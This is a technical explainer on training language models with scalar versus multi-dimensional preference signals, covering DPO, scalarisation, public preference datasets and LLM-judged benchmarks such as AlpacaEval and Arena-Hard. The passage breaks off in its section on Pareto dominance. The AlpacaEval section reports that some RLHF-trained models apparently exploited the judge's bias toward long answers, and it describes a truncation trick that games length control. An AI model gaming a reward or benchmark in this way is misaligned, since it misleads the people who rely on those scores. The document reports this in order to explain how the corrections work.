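# Comparing language models trained on scalar and on multi-dimensional preference signals: benchmarks, results and confounds

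## What is the difference between a scalar and a multi-dimensional preference signal?

A scalar preference signal is a single verdict or score for a language model's whole answer. A multi-dimensional signal consists of several separate judgements of the same answer, such as one each for correctness, safety and clarity. These judgements come from a person, or another model standing in for one, who compares answers to the same prompt. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to make its answers suit its users, and much of this later training relies on such preferences.

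Researchers have proposed many multi-dimensional training methods, and their papers usually report higher scores than scalar methods on public benchmarks. How to interpret these results depends partly on how long a method keeps the judgements separate. Many of these methods add the judgements up into one number before the model learns from them.

### From a preference pair to a training update

The usual raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "lose"). A pair records only an order. To learn from it, developers need an assumption about where such orders come from, and most use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It supposes that each answer has a hidden quality, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between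 their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the first answer beats the second, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives the better answer about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. Because every answer has exactly one reward, the model has no room for circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. (General preference models, which describe each answer by several numbers, do have room for them.)

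In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the policy, meaning the language model itself, to earn high reward while staying close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their derivation begins from the fact that the best possible policy for the RLHF objective has an exact formula: take the reference policy's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant $\beta$ sets how firmly training holds the policy near the reference. Solving that formula for the reward gives

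$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of producing answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference policy's probability of the same answer, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains of the reward is a score that comes from the policy itself,

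$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy. For a single preference pair, the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO) is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and training works on the average of this quantity over the whole dataset of pairs. Minimising this loss pushes up the probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a larger push when the policy currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. No term in the loss refers to the reason why $y_w$ won.

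### What one verdict leaves out

Suppose a grader scores two answers from 0 to 4 on five aspects:

| Aspect | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2 |
| Correctness | 4 | 2 |
| Safety | 4 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 |
| Clarity | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Answer A has the higher average score, so the pair enters the dataset with A as chosen and B as rejected. DPO then raises the probability of all of A, including its muddled prose, and lowers the probability of all of B, including its clear prose. Over thousands of pairs, much of this effect on clarity cancels out if clarity isn't systematically linked to the other aspects. If clear answers tend to be rejected for other reasons, the policy learns to write unclearly.

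The verdict also doesn't show how narrow the win was or how the scores were averaged. Scores of 3.2 and 3.0 produce the same pair as 4 and 0, and if clarity counted twice, B would win by 3.17 to 2.83.

In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) start from this kind of case, an answer that is correct but unclear. They add that quality also varies within an answer, since a chosen answer can contain poor sentences and a rejected answer good ones. They count a signal's dimensions by the axes along which its scores vary. A 0-dimensional signal is one score or verdict for the whole answer. A 1-dimensional signal is a list, with one score for each aspect or one for each segment (usually a sentence). A 2-dimensional signal is a table, with a row for each segment and a column for each aspect. These terms can be confusing, because five aspect scores for a whole answer are "1-dimensional" here, while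 other authors would speak of five dimensions. Both the list and the table are multi-dimensional in the ordinary sense that they contain several separate judgements.

### Two datasets with aspect scores

Public data with multi-dimensional preference signals is scarce. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, a 2025 paper, chose UltraFeedback and HelpSteer as the most suitable large public datasets with more than two aspects. Much of the research on multi-dimensional signals uses one of these or HelpSteer's successor, HelpSteer2.

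For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for each score. The researchers showed GPT-4 the four answers to a prompt side by side to guard against drifting standards.

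*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from the chip maker NVIDIA, is smaller and uses human graders. About 1,000 annotators rated two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three people rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly coincide, with a correlation of 0.943, while helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.06. Annotators agreed more on helpfulness and correctness (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on coherence and complexity (about 0.43).

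### Labels, reward model, update

Separate scores can survive or merge at three places on the way from a grader's judgement to a change in the policy: in the labels, in the reward model, and in the training update itself. The merging has a name, scalarisation. In its usual, linear form it is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

where $r_i$ is the score on aspect $i$, $k$ is the number of aspects and $w_i$ is the weight that somebody has decided to give that aspect.

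UltraFeedback labels each answer with four scores, but a large share of the models trained on it never received those scores separately. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) averaged the four scores, took the answer with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. This produced ordinary preference pairs for DPO. Wang, Dong and colleagues did something similar with HelpSteer2 in their first round of DPO. They ranked each pair by helpfulness alone and discarded ties, which left 7,221 pairs from roughly 10,100 training prompts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still reduces the labels to one number: a judge model scores each of the four UltraFeedback aspects in turn, and the plain average becomes the overall score.

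A "scalar baseline" may therefore be trained on an average of several aspect scores, and grading by aspect could help even though the average discards the separate scores. Cui and colleagues trained two reward models on the same mix of data, one with the average of four aspect scores and the other with a single overall score that GPT-4 gave in a different prompt. Across four test sets, the first agreed with human preferences 71.0% of the time and the second 69.9%. About three quarters of the gap came from one test set, WebGPT, where the figures were 65.2% and 62.0%. Both reward models learned from one number per answer, so any advantage came from grading each aspect, not from keeping the scores separate. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that even this interpretation is uncertain, because GPT-4 saw all four answers when it gave the aspect scores but only one when it gave the overall score.

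The reward model that Wang, Dong and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 has five outputs, one per attribute, so the attributes stay separate through reward modelling. Before reinforcement learning, and before a second round of DPO, the team combined these outputs into a single "goodness" score of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, leaving out complexity and verbosity. They chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones on the prompts of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

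Weights like these can mislead because, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence on the total. Helpfulness and correctness carry about three quarters of the weight in the goodness score, and their correlation is 0.943, so the score comes close to counting one quality twice.

In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) let users choose the weights when they use the model. During training, they vary the weights and include them in the policy's instructions, so that a user can later request, for example, 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity. The reward for each training example is still a single weighted sum, but the policy learns a range of trade-offs instead of one.

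Combining several rewards into a scalar before the training update can discard information. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *GDPO* that developers with several rewards generally add them before computing the advantage, and illustrate the problem with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer satisfies neither criterion and the other satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer satisfies both criteria, the totals are 0 and 2 but the advantages are the same, so satisfying the second criterion doesn't increase that answer's advantage.

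They fix this by computing an advantage for each reward separately and then adding the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that when the rewards are summed first, the algorithm treats any two sets of scores with the same weighted total identically. In the table above, A's scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1 would have the same effect as 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

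Methods that use separate normalisation still scalarise. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) classes separate normalisation as implicit weighting, because the advantages are still merged before the policy is updated and conflicting preferences can still interfere with one another. 2D-DPO also partly scalarises, because its loss treats each sentence of an answer separately but combines the sentence's five aspect scores in a weighted sum. A method can thus be multi-dimensional in its labels, its reward model or part of its update, and which of these applies is seldom clear from its name.

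### The case for each kind of signal

A scalar signal is simple and takes little work, because an annotator makes one comparison, the training objective is one number, and nobody has to defend a set of weights. Song (2026) writes in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers build preference data, that keeping several objectives complicates the optimisation and makes convergence slower and less stable. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021, for reinforcement learning in general, that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, so having several goals does not mean an agent needs several rewards. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a direct reply, disputes their preference for the scalar formulation. For language models, the argument Silver and colleagues made holds only to the extent that somebody knows the right weights and knows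 that they are the same for every prompt and user.

The best-known result in favour of scalar signals is in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), who also made the multi-attribute HelpSteer2 dataset. They trained one reward model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on helpfulness alone. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the helpfulness-only model reached 93.0 and the five-attribute model 92.4. They note that the simpler model also avoids possible conflicts between attributes and needs no weighted sum. A gap of 0.6 points between two single models is weak evidence that the extra attributes do harm, and the five-attribute model did better on the benchmark's hardest chat questions, scoring 85.5 against 84.2. The result is better evidence that the extra attributes added little, which would be unsurprising,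 since one nearly duplicates helpfulness and two are hard for annotators to agree on.

The same work also shows that an overall verdict contains information that the ratings miss. Annotators rated the answers and also compared them directly. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A reward model trained first on ratings and then on comparisons scored 93.7, while the best models trained on only one of the two scored 93.0 and 92.7.

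Wang, Lin and colleagues argue that a single reward puts all answers in one ranking, but people rank answers differently. Some users want fuller answers and others want shorter ones, and a reward that averages over them serves the majority. Training on a fixed weighted sum of objectives aims at one point on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another.

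A second argument is that a reward model trained on a scalar signal can learn shortcuts. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, so a model trained only on verdicts may come to reward length itself. Wang, Dong and colleagues credit their separate verbosity output with helping the model distinguish helpfulness from length. Song argues more generally that training on a single reward favours whichever component is easiest to raise.

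Multi-dimensional preference data also need not require more judgements than scalar data. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* proposes dividing the pairs among the aspects, so that each annotator applies one criterion to one portion of the data. A single criterion is often easier to apply than an overall judgement that combines several.

Separate scores should help more when the aspects disagree more often, and datasets differ in how often that happens. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between pairs of UltraFeedback aspects. In HelpSteer, by contrast, concision and helpfulness favoured different answers in 77% of pairs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found conflicts in 58–80% of the pairs its method selected for training from HelpSteer, compared with 29–44% of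 those from UltraFeedback. These shares overstate the conflict in the full datasets because the method tends to select conflicting pairs.

However, training on two highly correlated aspects does not always improve both. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* used a multi-objective variant of DPO to train policies on the highly correlated pairs of UltraFeedback aspects, and every policy got worse on the second aspect, whatever the weights. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) instead trained on one UltraFeedback aspect after the other with ordinary DPO, and found that progress on one carried over to the other.

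## Which public benchmarks are used, and how do they turn answers into a score?

Papers on preference training commonly report results on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and sometimes on WildBench. In all four, the tested model answers a fixed list of prompts, another language model (the judge) grades the answers, and a formula turns the grades into one number. In most of them, the judge grades each answer by comparing it with one from an anchor, a model that stays the same for every tested model.

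In all four, the judge returns a single overall verdict or score. These benchmarks therefore give a scalar grade even to training methods that keep correctness, safety and clarity separate up to the policy update.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Anchor | Default judge | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | none | GPT-4 | a score out of 10 for each turn |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | a probability that the tested answer is better |
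| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | one of five verdicts |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative | o3-mini (hard prompts) | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | one of five verdicts |
| WildBench | 1,024 | three models | GPT-4 Turbo | one of five verdicts, or a score from 1 to 10 |

Most of these designs date from 2023 and 2024 but are still in use. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a new preference-training method on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Two studies of judging also use them. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses Arena-Hard v2.0 and AlpacaEval. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) uses Arena-Hard v2.0 and counts AlpacaEval and WildBench among the major open evaluation pipelines.

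### MT-Bench

MT-Bench, the oldest and simplest of the four benchmarks, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It has 80 manually written questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

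GPT-4 scores the answer to each turn out of 10, and the benchmark score is the plain average of all 160 scores:

$$\text{MT-Bench score} = \frac{1}{160} \sum_{i=1}^{80} \left( g_{i,1} + g_{i,2} \right)$$

where $g_{i,1}$ and $g_{i,2}$ are the scores for the first and second turn of question $i$. There is no anchor, so testing a new model takes only 160 gradings. The drawback, as Zheng and colleagues point out, is that a judge who sees one answer at a time may miss small differences between two models, and that absolute scores may shift when the judge changes. There was also little room at the top from the start, since GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 in 2023.

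GPT-4 was poor at grading maths at the time. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It made this error in 6 trials when told to solve the problem itself before grading, and in 3 when shown a reference answer that it had produced separately.

The same researchers launched Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each chatbot. Running Chatbot Arena for every new training experiment would be too slow and expensive, so the other benchmarks try to predict its human ranking. In 2024 an automatic evaluation cost about \$10 to \$20 per model.

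### AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from the test sets of five earlier projects: Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Vicuna and Koala. Many are easy. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) cites "What is the capital of Australia?" as an example and counts more than 20 requests for recipes, while coding makes up 6% of the prompts and maths 3%.

For each of its 805 prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare the tested model's answer with one from an anchor model, also GPT-4 Turbo, in random order. The benchmark grew out of AlpacaFarm, a simulator for preference training. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes AlpacaFarm-style judging as having the judge name its preferred answer without having to explain the choice. AlpacaEval 2.0 records the probability that the judge prefers the tested answer, and the raw score, or win rate, is the average of this probability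 over all prompts. For example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 on two prompts give a win rate of 55% over the two.

AlpacaEval's raw win rate favors long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the anchor model's ordinary answers with answers it gave under different length instructions. Its win rate against the ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* therefore estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

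Their method is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms. For tested model $m$, anchor $b$ and prompt $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the predicted chance that $m$ wins is

$$q = \sigma\Big( \underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b} \tanh\Big( \tfrac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))} \Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\, \gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}} \Big)$$

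Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The first term is the general strength of the model relative to the anchor. The second term divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies $\tanh$, which limits the result to between −1 and 1, so each additional paragraph matters less than the one before. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how much that difficulty affects this model compared with the anchor.

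To obtain the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues fit the regression, delete the length term and average what is left over the prompts:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

An invented example shows how this can change which model leads. On one prompt, the third term is zero and $\phi$ is 1 for both models. Model A is weaker than Model B, but its answer is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's, while Model B's is half a standard deviation shorter than the anchor's.

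| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Length term | tanh(1) = +0.76 | tanh(−0.5) = −0.46 |
| Sum | −0.04 | −0.86 |
| Chance of beating the anchor | 49% | 30% |
| Chance without the length term | 31% | 40% |

Length had a similar effect on the real leaderboard of March 2024. Snorkel's DPO-trained Mistral model, set up to produce 16 answers and keep the best, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 29.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Its answers were nearly twice as long as Claude's. After length control, it had 30.0% and Claude had 40.4%. The models that lost the most places were open models trained with RLHF, and Dubois and colleagues think it plausible that such models had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. Raw and length-controlled win rates can therefore give quite different results when comparing preference-training methods, and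 a paper that reports only the raw rate doesn't rule out longer answers as the explanation for a higher score.

A first regression over all models on the leaderboard estimates the 805 difficulty values. Each model's coefficients are then fitted only to the verdicts on its own answers, so adding a new model leaves the old scores unchanged. As with an ordinary win rate, the anchor always scores 50% against itself, and swapping the tested model and the anchor turns a score of 30% into 70%.

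The regression also mildly penalizes large values of $\phi$. Without this penalty, a developer could cut all of a model's bad answers to a few characters, and the regression would attribute the resulting losses to length. Dubois and colleagues tried this trick with GPT-4's answers. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, while the length-controlled win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, so the trick still worked, but less well.

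The correction works better against ordinary prompting for longer or shorter answers. Under such prompts, the anchor model's scores ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. But the correction also assumes that length in itself deserves no credit, so the regression treats an answer that is longer because it covers more the same as one that is padded.

### Arena-Hard v0.1

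In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) wanted harder prompts written by real users. They started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to check each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. They removed prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics that averaged fewer than five. From the remaining topics, they chose 250 at random and took two prompts from each, for a total of 500. By Lin and colleagues' count, over 57% of these prompts concern coding and debugging.

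The anchor is GPT-4-0314, OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4, and the default judge is GPT-4 Turbo. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt. It then compares both answers with its own, corrects mistakes, and checks for helpfulness, relevance, concision, missing information and, where the prompt calls for it, creativity. Finally, it must rate the first answer against the second as significantly better, slightly better, about the same, slightly worse or significantly worse.

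The judge compares each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time. Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when two very similar answers were swapped. Its inconsistent verdicts usually favoured whichever answer came first. Judging both orders gives 1,000 verdicts per tested model.

The verdicts don't count equally. In Arena-Hard's scoring, as Yorke describes it, a strong preference counts as three wins, a slight preference as one, and a tie as half a win. A Bradley–Terry model then converts the results into a win rate against the anchor. Without any correction for style, and with only one opponent, this comes to a weighted share of wins:

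$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{3W_s + W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{3W_s + W + T + L + 3L_s}$$

where $W_s$ and $W$ are the numbers of strong and slight wins, $T$ is the number of ties, and $L$ and $L_s$ are the numbers of slight and strong losses. Suppose a model wins 400 comparisons, 50 of them strongly, ties 200 and loses 400, 200 of them strongly. Its ordinary win rate, with ties as half, is 50%. Its Arena-Hard score is 600/1,500, or 40%. A training method that mainly prevents very bad answers can therefore gain several points here without winning more often.

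Arena-Hard scores also come with confidence intervals. Li, Chiang and colleagues resample the verdicts with replacement 100 times, recompute the scores each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a common starting point for preference-training experiments, scored 20.6, with an interval of about two points either way. These intervals account for variation from sampling the verdicts, but not for variation between training runs.

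### Style control

Arena-Hard's counterpart to length control covers formatting as well. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and how densely the answer uses headers, bold text and lists. For two answers with model strengths $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the chance that the first wins becomes

$$P = \sigma\Big(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \sum_{s=1}^{4} \gamma_s z_s\Big), \qquad z_s = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{s,1} - f_{s,2}}{f_{s,1} + f_{s,2}}\right)$$

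where $f_{s,1}$ and $f_{s,2}$ are the amounts of feature $s$ in the two answers and $\gamma_s$ is its influence on the verdict. The score then comes from the $\beta$ values alone. The fraction is there because a difference of 20 tokens is trivial between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where it gives 0.02, but large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where it gives 0.33.

When Li, Chiang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to explain things in as much detail as possible, its score without style control rose from 44.5 to 53.5. Style control removed the whole gain, with the detailed version scoring 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

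AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model, while Arena-Hard estimates one set of style effects for all models together. A style-controlled Arena-Hard score can therefore depend on which other models are in the calculation, so two papers with the same answers and verdicts could report slightly different scores.

### What changed in Arena-Hard v2.0

Version 2.0 has new prompts, a new anchor and new judges. It contains 500 hard prompts, which Yorke divides into 253 on coding and 247 on maths, and 250 creative-writing prompts, also from Chatbot Arena. The anchor for the hard prompts is o3-mini, a later OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The judge still gives one of five verdicts for each order of the two answers.

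The default judge is less clear. Yorke found that the documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, but the code defaults to GPT-4.1.

An Arena-Hard score of 50 means parity with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on v0.1 and with o3-mini on v2.0. There is no way to convert scores between the two versions. "Arena-Hard" in a results table is therefore ambiguous unless the paper also specifies the version, the judge, and whether style control was applied.

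### WildBench

Lin and colleagues took WildBench's 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. They dropped tasks that three strong models all rated as easy, and kept up to four earlier turns of a conversation as context. The tasks are longer and more varied than those in the other benchmarks. For example, one user wants a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, full of data and with references to ancient Indian history.

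Each task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. For the G20 essay, the questions include whether it exceeds 1,200 words and whether it has the historical references. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives the checklist and writes an analysis of strengths and weaknesses before giving its judgment.

WB-Reward, one of WildBench's two scores, compares the tested model's answers with those of three anchor models of different strength: GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat. A much better answer earns +1, a slightly better one +0.5, a tie 0, a slightly worse one −0.5 and a much worse one −1. WB-Reward is the average over all tasks and anchors. An optional length rule turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than $K$ characters longer. Of the values Lin and colleagues tried, $K = 500$ matched human rankings best.

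WB-Score needs no anchor. The judge gives each answer a mark $S$ from 1 to 10, which WildBench rescales to

$$S' = (S - 5) \times 2$$

so that a borderline answer gets 0 and an 8 becomes 6. The final score is the average. Both measures apply several criteria to an answer, but the individual answers to the checklist never enter the formula.

### Agreement with human rankings

The usual way to validate such a benchmark is to rank some models by benchmark score and by Chatbot Arena rating, then correlate the two rankings. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Both columns in this table use Chatbot Arena rankings from spring 2024, so the figures are historical and the models are long out of date.

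| Benchmark | 20 leading models (Li, Chiang and colleagues) | 14 models, hard prompts only (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.899 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | – | 0.960 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.919 | 0.924 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 0.932 | 0.965 |
| WildBench, WB-Score | – | 0.943 |
| WildBench, WB-Reward without length rule | – | 0.978 |

In both columns, the researchers' own benchmark has the highest correlation. Dubois and colleagues also ranked their own benchmark highest among those they knew of, reporting that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. Among the 14 models in the last column, length control lowered the correlation. The size of these differences depends on which models and which human votes are compared, and Dubois and colleagues' own test of their improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual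 0.05 threshold. A difference of a few hundredths in correlation is therefore hard to justify as a reason for a paper to choose one of these benchmarks over another.

Li, Chiang and colleagues obtained Arena-Hard's best-known figure, a 98.6% correlation with the human ranking, by applying style control both to the benchmark and to the human votes on hard prompts. Without style control on the benchmark, the correlation is 0.949 with the style-controlled human ranking and 0.932 with the ordinary one.

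A high rank correlation is also fairly easy to achieve when the models differ a lot, but they seldom do in a comparison of training methods. Li, Chiang and colleagues therefore counted how many pairs of models each benchmark could separate with non-overlapping 95% intervals. Arena-Hard separated 87.4%, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench only 22.6%, despite MT-Bench's correlation of 0.899. Agreement on single votes also depends on how much the models differ. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. But GPT-4's agreement with people was only about 70% when the two models were nearly equal, and approached 100% when one was much stronger. Two policies trained from the same starting model, one on scalar and one on multi-dimensional signals, will usually be nearly equal,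 so agreement will usually be at the low end of that range.

Some of the largest disagreements between benchmarks also involve preference-trained models. Lin and colleagues discuss a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 44.7%, ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct's 34.4%, but it trailed the larger model on Arena-Hard (33.8 against 41.1) and WB-Reward (14 against 21). Lin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to AlpacaEval's easy tasks and its simple instructions to the judge. SimPO had raised the 8B model's scores on all three benchmarks, from 22.9% on AlpacaEval, 20.6 on Arena-Hard and −14.6 on WB-Reward, though the apparent size of the gain depended heavily on the benchmark.

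More recent figures for agreement with Chatbot Arena are lower. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ranked 22 newer models on Arena-Hard v2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and compared the result with Chatbot Arena's ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order. Tau averaged 0.48 over 22 possible anchors and was 0.486 with o3-mini as the anchor, whereas Arena-Hard v0.1 had reached 0.80 in 2024. A tau of 0.48 means that the two rankings agree on 74% of pairs, and 0.80 means 90%. The set-up may explain part of the drop, since the judge wasn't the official one, the scores were plain win rates without style control, and the human ranking covered all kinds of text prompts. Still, the 2024 correlations can't be assumed to hold for the models and benchmark versions of 2026.

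Even when a benchmark's scores correlate well with human votes across finished models, training that raises a model's score may not win it more human votes. Critics of Chatbot Arena had argued that a developer who trained on its data could improve performance there by 112%. LMArena, which runs the site, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the experiment behind this figure had used Arena-Hard, which relies on an LLM judge and has no human labels. It called Arena-Hard "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The same objection applies to any preference-training method whose only evidence is an Arena-Hard score.

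### Several qualities, one verdict

Arena-Hard's judge must assess helpfulness, relevance, concision, creativity and missing information, and WildBench's judge is given a checklist. Each judge merges these qualities before the scoring formula is applied, so scalarisation happens inside the judge, with unknown weights that may vary from prompt to prompt. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in MT-Bench, which combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single metric and largely neglects safety.

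Grading with separate criteria can still improve the final score. When Lin and colleagues removed the checklists from WildBench, the Pearson correlation between WB-Score and human ratings fell from 0.925 to 0.905. Averaging UltraFeedback's aspect scores brought a similarly small benefit in reward modelling.

An AlpacaEval judge could reasonably prefer either the correct but muddled answer A or the clearer answer B from the earlier example, and readers couldn't tell from the win rate whether correctness or clarity had decided the choice. A policy that writes more clearly and makes slightly more mistakes could get the same score as one that does the reverse.

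Benchmark scores may miss some benefits of multi-dimensional training. A gain in safety will barely change the score on 500 prompts about coding and maths. When a method lets users choose how to weight the dimensions, as the arithmetic control of Wang, Lin and colleagues does, researchers have to pick one setting to run the benchmark, so the score describes only one of the many points on the Pareto front that the method is meant to offer.

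## What does it mean to outperform a scalar baseline?

Researchers who report that a multi-dimensional method outperforms a scalar one can mean four different things:

- The new policy has a higher overall win rate, for example on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard.
- The new policy is better on some aspects and no worse on any other.
- The new policy has a higher score on its worst aspect.
- The new method gives users a better range of trade-offs to choose from.

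A policy that becomes much more helpful and slightly less safe may win more often overall despite losing on safety. A policy that gives up a lot of helpfulness for a little safety may raise its lowest aspect score but win less often. A policy that improves on every scored aspect can still lose overall if the judge favors something nobody scored, such as length. The last claim is about a set of policies, or one policy that users can adjust, rather than a single fixed policy.

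### Dominance and the worst aspect

The formal version of "no loss on any aspect" is Pareto dominance. Let $s_i(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ on aspect $i$. Policy $\pi$ dominates policy $\pi'$ if

$$s_i(\pi) \ge s_i(\pi') \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad s_j(\pi) > s_j(\pi') \text{ for at least one } j$$

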